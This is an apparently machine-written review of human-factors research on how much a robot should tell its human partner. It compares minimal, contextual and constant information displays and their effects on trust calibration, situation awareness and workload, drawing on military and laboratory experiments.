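# How much a robot should tell its human partner: minimal, contextual and constant information, and their effect on trust

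## What a robot tells its human partner, and what calibrated trust means

Robot-to-human transparency is what a robot reveals to its human partner about its state, aims, reasoning, expectations and limits. The subject belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Transparency matters because robots now do part of their work without direct steering, but their human partners still have to decide when to step in. To decide well, they need some idea of what the robot is doing. Infantry squads, rescue teams, drone supervisors and drivers of partly automated cars all face this decision. Much of the research has a military setting, including 53 per cent of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022).

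A small scouting robot is heading for a ridge ahead of a soldier on foot, who has the planned route on a map. Halfway there, the robot turns off into a gully. The soldier, a hundred metres back, can't tell whether it is avoiding soft ground, whether it has detected a person behind a wall, or whether its navigation has failed. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) gives a similar case, in which a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. Its human partner will wait if they know it is checking a victim for signs of life, but will suspect a fault if they think it is returning to base.

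When the robot changes route, the soldier's screen could show only the new heading (a minimal display), bring up an explanation triggered by the change (a contextual display), or continue a stream of status reports, reasons and forecasts that was already running before the turn (a constant display). How often information appears is a separate choice from how much appears at once, so even a constant display can be a single line of text.

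### What there is to show

Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought that researchers had understood transparency too narrowly, as an explanation of odd behaviour or a reliability figure. Lyons divides transparency into two kinds, according to what the information is about. Robot-to-human transparency is information about the robot and its view of the world, such as "Taking the gully route". Robot-of-human transparency is information about how the system reads the human and the teamwork between them, such as "Operator overloaded, robot continuing on automatic".

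On the robot-to-human side Lyons lists four bodies of information, which the paper calls models:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad rules it follows, including whether and when it may override a human order.
- The task model covers the current goal, progress towards it, errors, and how capable the robot is under present conditions.
- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. If it locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensors, a human who knows that the ground sensors are compromised can take over more of the navigation.
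- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A robot may have to climb to escape hostile fire, and its partner should know if its sensors work less well from higher up.

The robot-of-human side has a teamwork model (who is responsible for what, and how much autonomy the robot currently has) and a model of the human's state, such as fatigue or stress. The dispute over how much to show is mostly about the robot-to-human side, but a robot that adjusts its display to a tired partner also needs some information about that partner's state.

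Lyons suggests that training, rather than a screen, can supply much of this information, especially the robot's purpose and the principles behind its analysis. Lyons also advises caution with experiments on untrained volunteers, because someone who meets a robot for an hour must get from the display what a trained partner would already know.

### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. In the remote control of robots, a system is transparent when the operator hardly notices it, because the delay is short and the feedback is good, and the operator seems to handle the distant object directly. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing through" the system. "Seeing into" a system means being able to observe what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Robot-to-human transparency has this second meaning. Skraaning,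 Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, prefer to call it "apparency" because they find the double meaning troublesome.

Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to pitch the nose up too steeply. Boeing added software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb in manual flight. MCAS worked silently, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Faulty sensors set it off on Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, and both aircraft crashed as the pilots fought a system they could neither see nor understand.

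Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason for electronic stability control in cars to inform the driver when it corrects a loss of grip. Hiding automation seems to be a mistake when a person may have to intervene. Boeing wrongly assumed that no pilot would ever need to. Nobody can assume that about the soldier working with the scouting robot, who is there partly to catch its mistakes. Even a minimal display would give the soldier more information than those pilots had, because it would at least show that the robot had changed course.

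### The three SAT levels

Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used displays based on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the model, called SAT, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It sorts the information a display can convey into three levels. They took the idea from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The SAT levels describe the information a machine supplies to support a person's situation awareness. The messages below are made up for the scouting robot.

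| Content | What it covers | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| SAT level 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Leaving planned route. Heading for ridge through gully." |
| SAT level 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Ground on planned route too soft for wheels." |
| SAT level 3 | Projected outcome and chance of success | "Arrival 14:20, ten minutes late. Battery then at 40 per cent." |
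| Uncertainty | How far the information may be off | "Arrival could slip to 14:35. Gully map is two days old." |

Chen and colleagues put uncertainty inside level 3, because it affects any forecast. Some later experimenters tested it as a separate condition. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three projects that used the model, describes one such display for a simulated robotic mule, which carries supplies for an infantry squad. The basic version shows the mule's location, goal and resources. The second adds the top "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time, and the third adds predictions of resource use and arrival. The fullest version, which the experimenters label "1+2+3+U", also marks uncertainty with auras around the icons. So "all three levels" includes uncertainty in some studies but not in others.

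The numbering can also be misleading, because a display can skip a level even though the levels build on each other in Endsley's account. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. Experimenters still tend to add each level to the ones below it, as in the mule's display, so each step up adds a new kind of information and also increases the total amount. If people do better with the fuller display, either change could be the reason. Skraaning and colleagues object more basically that designers have interpreted the levels differently from one interface to the next, even within the laboratory that produced the model.

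The levels don't specify when the robot should show information or for how long. It could send all four messages once, when it turns into the gully, or keep them on the screen from start to finish.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as when the soldier lets the robot continue through the gully or calls it back. Other writers had used "trust" to mean a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See separate these meanings by treating trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs about the machine and in turn shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

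People's use of a robot often doesn't match their trust in it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. The danger of a task can also determine whether someone uses a robot. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, observe that a soldier might always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however confident the soldier is of disarming it by hand. Using a robot is therefore weak evidence of trusting it.

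Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997 as overreliance on automation. Too little trust leads to disuse, where people reject useful help. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

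An example with invented numbers shows how a person who trusts a robot more can make worse decisions about when to rely on it. Suppose the scouting robot proposes 20 detours, ten on open ground and ten in woodland. All the open-ground detours are sound, but five of the woodland ones are bad because branches interfere with the robot's sensors. One soldier rates trust in the robot at 6 out of 7 everywhere and accepts all 20. A second rates it at 6 on open ground and 3 in woodland, checks every woodland detour against the map, and rejects four of the five bad ones and none of the good ones. The second soldier's average rating is only 4.5, but this soldier makes one mistake, compared with five for the first. A third soldier, who rates the robot at 2 and refuses every detour, avoids the five bad ones but also loses 15 good ones.

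The second soldier's trust has what Lee and See call good resolution, meaning that differences in the robot's capability lead to differences in trust. It is also specific, because it changes with the conditions that affect the robot's performance. An average over the whole mission would hide both properties.

Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display shows that the robot is unreliable among trees, its human partner should trust it less there. Ososky and colleagues also argue for calibrating trust in a robot teammate rather than maximising it. Higher trust ratings with a fuller display are therefore not enough to show that the display helped.

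According to Lee and See, a display can calibrate trust by shaping the beliefs at the start of the chain. These beliefs draw on three kinds of information: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). People also infer one kind from another. For example, a soldier who knows that the robot navigates by camera can guess, before anything goes wrong, that it will do badly in fog.

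In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) treat trust as calibrated when people neither misuse nor disuse the system. Researchers can test this by counting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The test is indirect, however, because they must infer an attitude from behaviour, and the bomb example shows how much the two can differ.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead to an error of commission, where the soldier follows a "path clear" message despite a visible tripwire, or an error of omission, where the soldier walks into the tripwire because the robot raised no alarm. Complacency is a related problem, in which people poorly monitor a machine that seems to be working well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention.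 A fuller display might reduce automation bias by giving the soldier something to check, or increase it if a stated reason makes bad advice more convincing. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure whether the display helps soldiers tell good advice from bad or just makes them agree more often.

### Situation awareness, workload and how researchers measure them

The soldier has to stay aware of both the robot and the surroundings. A soldier reading about the gully isn't watching the treeline, so a display that improves awareness of the robot can reduce awareness of the surroundings. In the experiment with the robotic mule, participants had to watch a virtual landscape for threats while following the robot on its display.

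Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person with limited capacity. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain why theory alone cannot predict the effect of extra information on workload. Extra information gives the person more to read and combine, but it may also save them from working out what the robot is doing. The question is still open, and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examines how transparency affects workload, situation awareness and trust together.

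Studies use much the same measures, and each has a weakness. Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about the system, such as that it is dependable. They record an attitude but don't show whether the system deserves it. To measure situation awareness, experimenters typically pause a simulation and ask what is happening and what will happen next. They can mark the answers right or wrong, but the pauses interrupt the task. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, has people rate their workload on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration, usually after the task. Eye tracking records where people look and how wide their pupils are, but pupils react to the brightness of the screen as well as to mental effort. Some experimenters add a second task and treat worse performance on it as a sign that the first is using up mental capacity. Response time,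 the interval between a message and the person's decision, is the easiest measure to collect but perhaps the hardest to interpret. A soldier who takes four seconds longer to decide on a detour may be confused by the display or may be checking the map.

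## Minimal, contextual and constant displays, and an experiment that compared them

A minimal policy tells the partner only what they need to know, such as the robot's current goal or the result. A contextual policy adds information when an event or a sign of misplaced trust calls for it, or when the partner asks. A constant policy gives information continuously, whether or not anything has changed.

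A designer has three separate choices: how much the robot shows, what the information is about, and when it appears. "Minimal", "contextual" and "constant" describe different choices, so they aren't low, medium and high levels of a single scale. "Minimal" describes how much the robot shows, and "constant" describes when it shows it. "Contextual" also describes timing, but it partly determines the content too, because a message triggered by an event will usually be about that event.

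### A blocked road

Suppose the scouting robot has a ten-minute mission to reach a ridge by road. At 4:05 into the mission, it comes to a fallen tree. It takes a field track around the tree, rejoins the road and arrives at 10:00. The mission and the messages below are invented.

| Policy | Messages in ten minutes | What the robot sends about the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 2: the goal at the start, the result at the end | Nothing |
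| Contextual | 4: departure, blocked road, return to the road, arrival | At 4:05: "Road blocked by fallen tree. Taking field track." |
| Constant | 60: position, speed and obstacles every ten seconds | At 4:10: "Grid 417. Speed zero. Tree across road, three metres ahead." |

With the minimal display, the partner knows at 4:05 only that the robot set out for the ridge. If the robot is out of sight, the partner has no reason to think anything has happened. Another designer might define the minimum as the robot's current heading. The screen would then show the turn onto the field track but not the tree, and the partner would be as puzzled as the soldier who watched the robot turn off into the gully.

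The contextual message describes both the problem and the robot's response, and it stands out because it is the first since departure. But the robot sends it only if it detects the tree. If the robot mistakes the trunk for a shadow, the partner receives no message, just as on an easy drive, and can't tell the difference.

In the constant stream, the tree first appears in message 25, after 24 routine messages. A partner who is still reading learns within five seconds that the robot has stopped and why, but needs later messages to work out which way it is going. If the partner stopped reading at message ten, they know about as little as they would under the minimal policy. One advantage of the constant stream is that the partner can notice a radio failure within about ten seconds.

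The number of messages is also a poor guide to the amount of information. Sixty two-word messages and four 30-word messages both total 120 words.

### How experiments mix amount, content and timing

Older people who tried a robot that follows its user and carries their belongings preferred a display that was both minimal and constant, with only basic status information but given continuously. *User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults* (Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2021) reports a sequence of studies with 35 people aged 62 and over that settled one design choice at a time. The first choice was the level and content of the information, based on an adapted version of the SAT levels. The robot might acknowledge a command, report that it was following two metres behind, or warn that it would soon slow down because the floor surface was about to change.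 Later studies compared voice with tones, and continuous with occasional messages. The findings concern preference on a 40-metre walk down a corridor, and a soldier who also has to watch a treeline might choose differently.

Most experimenters have not separated these choices so carefully. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot guide dog with 12 people, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted but wearing eye masks. The robot spoke in phrases of at most eight words. In one version, it described obstacles every three seconds. In another, it added the planned route at the same interval, so these two versions differed mainly in content. In a third, it also included the route, but spoke every two seconds and used four camera frames instead of one, to avoid missing obstacles.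 Participants generally rated the three-second version with route information highest. They could have preferred it to the two-second version because of its slower pace or because of what the robot described, and the difference in trust was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three versions were constant displays, at 20 or 30 messages a minute, so the experiment does not show whether a guide robot should speak only when it is about to turn.

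*Bridging the Awareness Gap* (2026), a study of robots distributed around a home, compared robots whose state was fully hidden with robots that reported it fully in real time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test anything in between, such as a notice sent only when a robot fails, and that a partial display might bring similar benefits with less interruption. An advantage for full reporting over silence therefore does not show that full reporting is better than a contextual display.

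Research on the SAT model has mostly varied the amount and content of the information displayed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five early experiments and sorted their displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency. A "very high" display isn't necessarily a constant one. The highest level did not always produce the best outcome, and the trust results conflicted. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when the display included the system's reasoning, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. In a robot-arm study, *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), trust also did not rise steadily with the amount of information shown.

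### Higher trust with a constant stream

In *The Influence Of Modality And Transparency On Trust In Human-Robot Interaction*, Sanders, Wixon and colleagues (2014) varied how much information participants received from a robotic teammate, and whether it came as text, sound or graphics. According to the abstract, participants reported higher trust at the "constant" level, where the robot supplied a continuous stream of information, and the form of the messages had little influence on trust.

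The abstract does not describe the task or give the number of participants or the size of the effect. It supports the claim that people trusted the robot more with the constant stream than at the other levels, but it names only the constant level and does not rank the minimal and contextual displays. Olatunji and colleagues describe what seems to be the same experiment, with a simulated robot on a desktop computer and undergraduates aged 18 to 22. If it is the same one, the participants had little to lose by trusting the robot, whereas Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability.

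It is also unclear why the constant stream raised trust. A constant stream normally delivers more information than an occasional message, so the amount of information, rather than its timing, could have been the cause. People may also have taken the regular reports as a sign that the robot was dependable at navigation, though reporting punctually every ten seconds only shows that a robot can report reliably.

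Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite the result to support the claim that people are more likely to misunderstand team members or see them as unreliable without transparency. The higher trust ratings are consistent with the claim about unreliability, but the experiment's abstract mentions no test of understanding. Webb and Hunt don't assume that more trust is always better, as their scheme for managing trust during a mission includes lowering it when a robot's abilities become a poor match for the task.

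A trust rating alone can't show whether trust is too high. A rating of 5.5 out of 7 may suit a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time, but is probably overtrust if the robot is right only 60 per cent of the time. The abstract reports neither the robot's reliability nor when participants relied on it.

The same difficulty arises in an experiment that closely resembles the blocked road. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 people on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned path. They varied whether the robot explained the change and whether the outcome was good or bad. Trust stayed stable when the robot explained itself. A designer would want that after a sound detour, but it could be a mistake after a careless one. The partner can't tell from one detour which kind it was, since a sound decision can turn out badly.

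Favourable ratings can even accompany worse performance. In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) paired participants with a simulated robot for a task modelled on a cordon-and-search operation, in which soldiers seal off an area and search it. The robot either only gave information or also asked the participant for information. Participants rated the robot that asked questions as more likeable and more intelligent, but they missed more targets when they worked with it.

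### How to test calibration

An imperfect robot can still be a great help, but Ososky, Sanders and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants Of System Transparency And Its Influence On Trust*, argue that the benefit depends on how well the operator understands its behaviour and state. Testing this requires varying the robot's reliability separately from its display. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, criticise earlier research for typically confounding the two. They separated them in a simulated coffee factory, where the automation was right either 65 or 95 per cent of the time. *Transparency in HRI* (2021) examined errors and transparency together, using a robot that assessed patients with suspected Covid-19 when they arrived at a hospital. Errors affected trust, and the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was.

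A proper test of the three policies would pair each one with a reliable and an unreliable robot, making six groups. Suppose each participant sees 40 route changes and accepts or overrides each one. The experimenter decides in advance which changes are right, 36 for the reliable robot and 24 for the unreliable one. The results below are invented to show what such a test could reveal.

| Robot | Display | Right changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Correct decisions out of 40 |
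|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Minimal | 24 of 36 | 2 of 4 | 26 |
| Reliable | Contextual | 27 of 36 | 1 of 4 | 30 |
| Reliable | Constant | 34 of 36 | 3 of 4 | 35 |
| Unreliable | Minimal | 16 of 24 | 8 of 16 | 24 |
| Unreliable | Contextual | 18 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 30 |
| Unreliable | Constant | 23 of 24 | 12 of 16 | 27 |

An experimenter who used only the reliable robot would recommend the constant stream, because it leads to 35 correct decisions against 30 for the contextual display. With the unreliable robot, the contextual display leads to more correct decisions. People with the constant stream accept nearly every change from either robot, 37 from the reliable one and 35 from the unreliable one, which suits a robot that is nearly always right. People with the contextual display accept 28 changes from the reliable robot and 22 from the unreliable one, so their reliance follows the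 robot's performance more closely. A trust questionnaire would show whether their attitude changed along with their behaviour.

The test also has to give people a fair chance of catching a wrong change, because no policy can help if the map, the camera image and the display look the same whether a change is right or wrong. The contextual and constant groups should get the same words about each change at the same moment, so that the only difference is the routine messages the constant group gets in between. Those messages still add to the total amount of information, so another group could receive the same routine information in one block just before each decision, which would help to separate the effect of amount from that of timing.

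The reliable robot makes only four wrong changes, so accepting one of them raises a participant's error rate by 25 percentage points. The experimenter would need many participants, or much longer missions, to measure how often people accept the mistakes of a robot that is almost always right.

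## The case for full and continuous information

Researchers have argued for full information more often than for constant information. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who proposed the SAT model, make the most developed argument, which is mostly about the content of the information. They want a robot to show its partner what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. Their 2018 review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, explains their reasons and describes the supporting experiments.

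A partner who can see the robot's goal and forecast can plan around them. The review compares this with human teams, whose members coordinate better when they share an understanding of the task, the equipment and each other's roles. This shared understanding lets each member predict what the others will do. If the scouting robot's display shows that the robot will reach the ridge ten minutes late, the soldier can hold the squad back without asking.

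Seeing the reasoning also lets the partner correct it. The review describes an imagined agent (a robot or program that pursues a goal by itself) whose plan accounts for three constraints. The human knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter, and tells the agent to ignore it. If the agent had shown only the plan, the human might never have noticed that a better one was available. Similarly, the scouting robot might take a longer route to stay in radio range when the soldier knows that a drone is now relaying the signal. The route looks slow but sensible on the map, so the soldier needs to see the reason for the detour to know that it is unnecessary.

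Chen and colleagues think that showing uncertainty can raise trust even in a less reliable machine, because people learn that the machine marks the cases where it may be wrong. They can then check the suggestions it marks as uncertain and accept the rest. Lee and See call this specific trust.

Arguments for showing all this continuously are harder to find. The closest is in the review's revision of the SAT model, which allows for plans that change during a mission. In its example, a vehicle can drive to a tree or to a sign. If it chooses the tree and then meets an obstruction, its forecast changes, which may lead it to choose another route or goal. A report from the start of the trip would then be out of date. That is a good reason to update the display whenever something changes, but a contextual display would do so too. A constant display has the added benefit of letting the partner check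 on the robot at any moment, including when the robot has failed to detect a problem. The laboratory's experiments did not test this benefit, because they varied what the display showed and not when it appeared.

Chen and colleagues don't want designers to put everything on the screen either. They cite advice to show a system's purpose, workings and past performance in a simplified form, such as one combined graphic, so that the operator can understand it.

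### The Autonomous Squad Member

One of the two main research programmes behind the argument is the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule that follows an infantry squad. It is one of seven projects that the US Department of Defense funded to study autonomy. The mule has competing motives, such as finishing the current mission and staying fit for later ones. It ranks them according to its surroundings, its remaining resources, the results of its earlier actions and what the squad seems to be doing. It then chooses an action, such as going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how that will affect its resources.

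A small panel of icons lets a soldier take all this in at a glance. The display also shows the robotic mule's estimate of what its human teammates are doing, so a soldier can notice when that estimate is wrong.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea with a story about a soldier on patrol. A display on the soldier's body armour starts to flash, showing that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another path. The display is contextual, as it flashes because there is something to report, which is odd for a research programme that supplies much of the evidence for full information.

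Their experiment tested something different. Forty-five students, in three groups of 15, watched an icon of the vehicle move along a map through six scenarios. All three groups had a display to monitor throughout, and only its content differed:

- The first group saw the current state of four resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications), each in green, yellow or red.
- The second group also saw zones on the map that could help or harm the vehicle, such as areas of shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground. These explained why a resource had dropped.
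- The third group also saw the resources the vehicle expected to have left at the end, and fainter zones where it was uncertain.

Boyce and colleagues expected situation awareness, trust and workload all to rise with each addition. Trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the task. It fell slightly in the first group, from 54.6 to 52.7, and in the third, from 61.5 to 60.1. The overall pattern was just significant (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed reliably. Rated workload did not differ significantly between groups.

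At the end, participants were asked which parts of the display had been useful. In the second group, 11 people named the zones. In the third group only three did, while 12 of the 15 named the basic resource icons and nobody named the predictions. People with the fullest display had mostly gone back to using the icons, which every group had. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the experiment as a pilot because the groups were small, and recommend that later studies have each person try every display.

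In a later experiment with the mule, participants used all four versions of its display while watching for threats. According to the 2018 review, they understood the mule's reasoning and predicted its future state better with all three SAT levels than with two. They also trusted it more with three levels than with one or two. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every version.

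These results support showing forecasts, but the benefits did not increase with each added level. Bhaskara, who reviewed what appears to be the same experiment, reports that people understood the mule's reasoning significantly better with three levels than with two, but not significantly better than with the most basic display. If stating the reasoning were enough for people to understand it, the two-level display should have done better than the basic one.

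Questions about situation awareness also tend to be easier for people whose display contains the answer. When Boyce and colleagues asked why a resource had dropped, the group with the basic display, which didn't show the zones, scored 31 per cent, while the two groups that could see the zones scored 86 and 79 per cent. The researchers therefore left that question out when they compared all three groups. Similarly, a forecast on the screen makes it easier to say what the mule will do next. Designers need to know that people can read the icons while doing something else, but that doesn't show that they would step in at the right moment. Neither experiment gave participants a proposal to accept or override.

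### IMPACT: accepting or rejecting a plan

The other programme, IMPACT, did let people make that decision. It developed a software agent that proposes plans for a team of unmanned vehicles, which may travel by air, land or sea. An operator can choose from templates called "plays", such as searching a route with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. The agent is therefore closer to an automated adviser than to a robot working alongside a soldier.

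In the laboratory version, college students had to defend a base. For each mission, the agent offered Plan A, which it recommended, and Plan B. The student had to weigh the commander's intent and the latest intelligence messages against each plan's vehicles, including their speed, sensor coverage and capabilities. Sometimes the agent was wrong and Plan B was the right choice.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) compared three displays in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. The first gave only the basic plan. The second added the reasoning, in text and in a circular chart whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The third added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and statements such as one saying that nobody could be sure how fog would affect speed. The rates below come from Bhaskara's account, and those for the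 basic plan were calculated from the increases given there.

| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Incorrect recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

This is the best evidence in either programme that fuller information can calibrate reliance. Suppose the agent makes 100 correct and 100 incorrect recommendations. At these rates, people with the basic display would accept 121 recommendations, including 45 incorrect ones. People with the fullest display would accept 108, including 19 incorrect ones. They would agree with the agent less often but make 170 correct decisions out of 200, compared with 131 for people with the basic display.

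Adding reasoning helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points but correct acceptances by only two, which was not significant. A statement about fog gives the student a reason to look again at Plan B, and may be most useful when Plan A is wrong.

The improvement does not seem to have required more time or effort, as the students' decision time and rated workload did not differ between the displays. They trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, while trust with the middle display did not differ reliably from either. Their trust in how the agent analysed information stayed the same across the displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

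That accuracy limits what the experiment can show about robots in the field. The students could safely use the agent's reasons to judge its plan, and the experiment shows that people can catch bad plans this way. The scouting robot's errors will often be in the reasons themselves, for example when it mistakes a shadow for a ditch and reports a ditch on its display. Its partner will then find bad plans harder to catch.

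Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task to separate forecasts from uncertainty. Their simplest display already included the agent's reasoning. The second added forecasts, such as which vehicle would arrive first. The third added uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it. In one case, it was uncertain how long a search would take, and the agent assumed it would be quick. They also moved most of this information from the map to a separate area below it.

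Participants made significantly better decisions with either of the fuller displays than with reasoning alone, and did best with the fullest one. Workload again did not rise, and people trusted the agent's analysis more when they saw more of it. This time, however, they took longer to decide. The 2018 review suggests that they spent the extra time reading and processing the added information. That may be time well spent when planning the defence of a base, but a soldier under fire may not have time to do the same.

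According to Bhaskara, an early report of the experiment found that participants also rated the display that included uncertainty as the least usable, but the report did not give the statistics needed to judge the difference. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an unmanned-vehicle interface based on the SAT model, describes the same combination of lower usability and better performance. A designer who relied on users' opinions might therefore remove the information that helped them most.

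*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers both programmes and concludes that as transparency increased, people and agents performed better together and people's trust was better calibrated. The IMPACT experiments support this. The mule experiments support only part of it, because they measured understanding and trust but not whether people relied on the mule at the right times. The laboratory's own result with RoboLeader, a convoy-planning agent, is less favourable. Giving people the reason for a route change made them less complacent, but also telling them how old the information was undid the improvement.

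### Three kinds of transparency and trust in a robot

Outside the Army laboratory, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, that people trust a more transparent robot more. They mainly wanted to develop a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems. To check that it worked, they varied whether a robot's behaviour was legible (people can tell what it is doing), explainable (they can tell why) and predictable (they can tell what it will do next). These properties correspond roughly to the three SAT levels, but the researchers varied each separately instead of adding it to the one before.

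In the first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. Legibility, explainability and predictability each raised trust in the robot's performance. Legibility and explainability also raised moral trust, which concerns qualities such as honesty, but predictability did not. The experiment found no interactions among the three, so there was no sign that one kind of information worked only alongside another. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a display can skip a SAT level when time is short.

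However, people did not judge the three qualities independently. A robot that explained itself also seemed more predictable, and explainability affected how predictable people found the robot more than predictability itself did. A partner may therefore feel able to anticipate a robot because it gives good explanations, whether or not they can predict what it will do next.

In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of a real robot, Pepper, behaving either transparently or not, and answered questions in English, German or Italian. Trust in the robot's performance was about 0.9 points higher in the transparent version, a fairly large effect (d = 0.73), and the effect on moral trust was about half that size. People who saw the transparent version also felt less anxious about the robot.

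Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency can lead to overtrust, but they could not test whether the extra trust was justified because the robot's reliability was the same in every version. Their participants also only watched the robot and never had to depend on it.

### When the robot leaves the planned route

Kox and colleagues studied the kind of surprise the soldier faces when the scouting robot turns into the gully. Their 82 participants, mostly university students, went on a virtual mission with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a drop site in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies and, on the way, count red and blue barrels that stood for possible bombs. The robot chose the path, and the participants had to stay close to it. A video had shown them the planned route, with strict instructions to follow it because the helicopter pilot knew the plan.

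On a training mission, the robot kept to the plan and crossed a river by a bridge. On the second mission, it turned off early, towards a part of the river that the participant could not yet see. The robot gave half the participants four short spoken updates on each mission. The update at the turn explained that the river had dried up, which made a faster route possible. For the other half, the robot was silent on both missions. At the end, half of each group read on a screen that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, and the other half read that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed.

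Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the second mission. Before the turn, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Right after it, trust in the silent robot had dropped while trust in the robot that explained itself stayed stable, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The gap shrank to 1.0 just before the outcome and 0.8 after it.

The mission's outcome mattered more than whether the robot explained itself. At the end, participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Failure reduced trust by about the same amount with or without an explanation, although Kox and colleagues had expected an explanation to soften the effect. Final ratings did not differ significantly between a robot that succeeded without explaining itself and one that explained itself but failed.

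The explanation did not measurably increase the participants' workload. Their ratings did not differ on any of the six NASA-TLX scales, and they counted the barrels equally well with and without the updates. But there were only four short messages, so these results are weak evidence about the workload from a robot that reports every ten seconds.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Only one of the two robots spoke, so the voice itself could have raised trust. Kox and colleagues reply that the robot also spoke during training, when trust did not differ between the groups. The groups may also have been unequal by chance. Participants whose missions would later succeed already rated the robot as more benevolent before it left the route, when their missions did not yet differ from the ones that would fail.

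The reply about the robot's voice is convincing, but it weakens the case for continuous information. On the training mission, routine updates such as "Moving to location: straight ahead" did not increase trust. Kox and colleagues think this is because the participants already knew the route from the video and everything was going to plan. Live messages began to affect trust when the robot did something unexpected. The experiment therefore supports explaining surprises more than it supports constant reporting, although no group heard the explanation without the routine updates.

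### Protecting trust and calibrating it

Keeping trust stable after a surprise is good only if the robot is trustworthy. In the missions that failed, the robot's explanation was wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried. Yet just before the outcome, participants who had heard this false explanation trusted the robot about as much as those who had heard a true one (p = 0.506). The wording was the same in both cases, so participants had little basis for telling them apart. A robot with a faulty sensor could have kept their trust in the same way.

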